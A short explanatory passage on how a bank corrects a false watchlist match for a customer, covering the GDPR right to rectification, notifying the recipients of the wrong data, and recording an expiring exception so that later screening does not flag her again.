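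If the passport shows that Ana Costa isn't the listed person, lifting the hold undoes only part of the harm, because the false match may also be in her case history, a monthly report and another bank's files. The GDPR gives her a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, and generally requires the bank to tell each recipient of the data about the correction unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The bank can use the log to find those recipients.

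The bank should also record why the match was false, or the next screening will flag her again for the same surname and birth year. It can store an exception for this customer and this list entry, with the passport evidence attached. The exception should expire when either record changes, because a revised entry could describe her.
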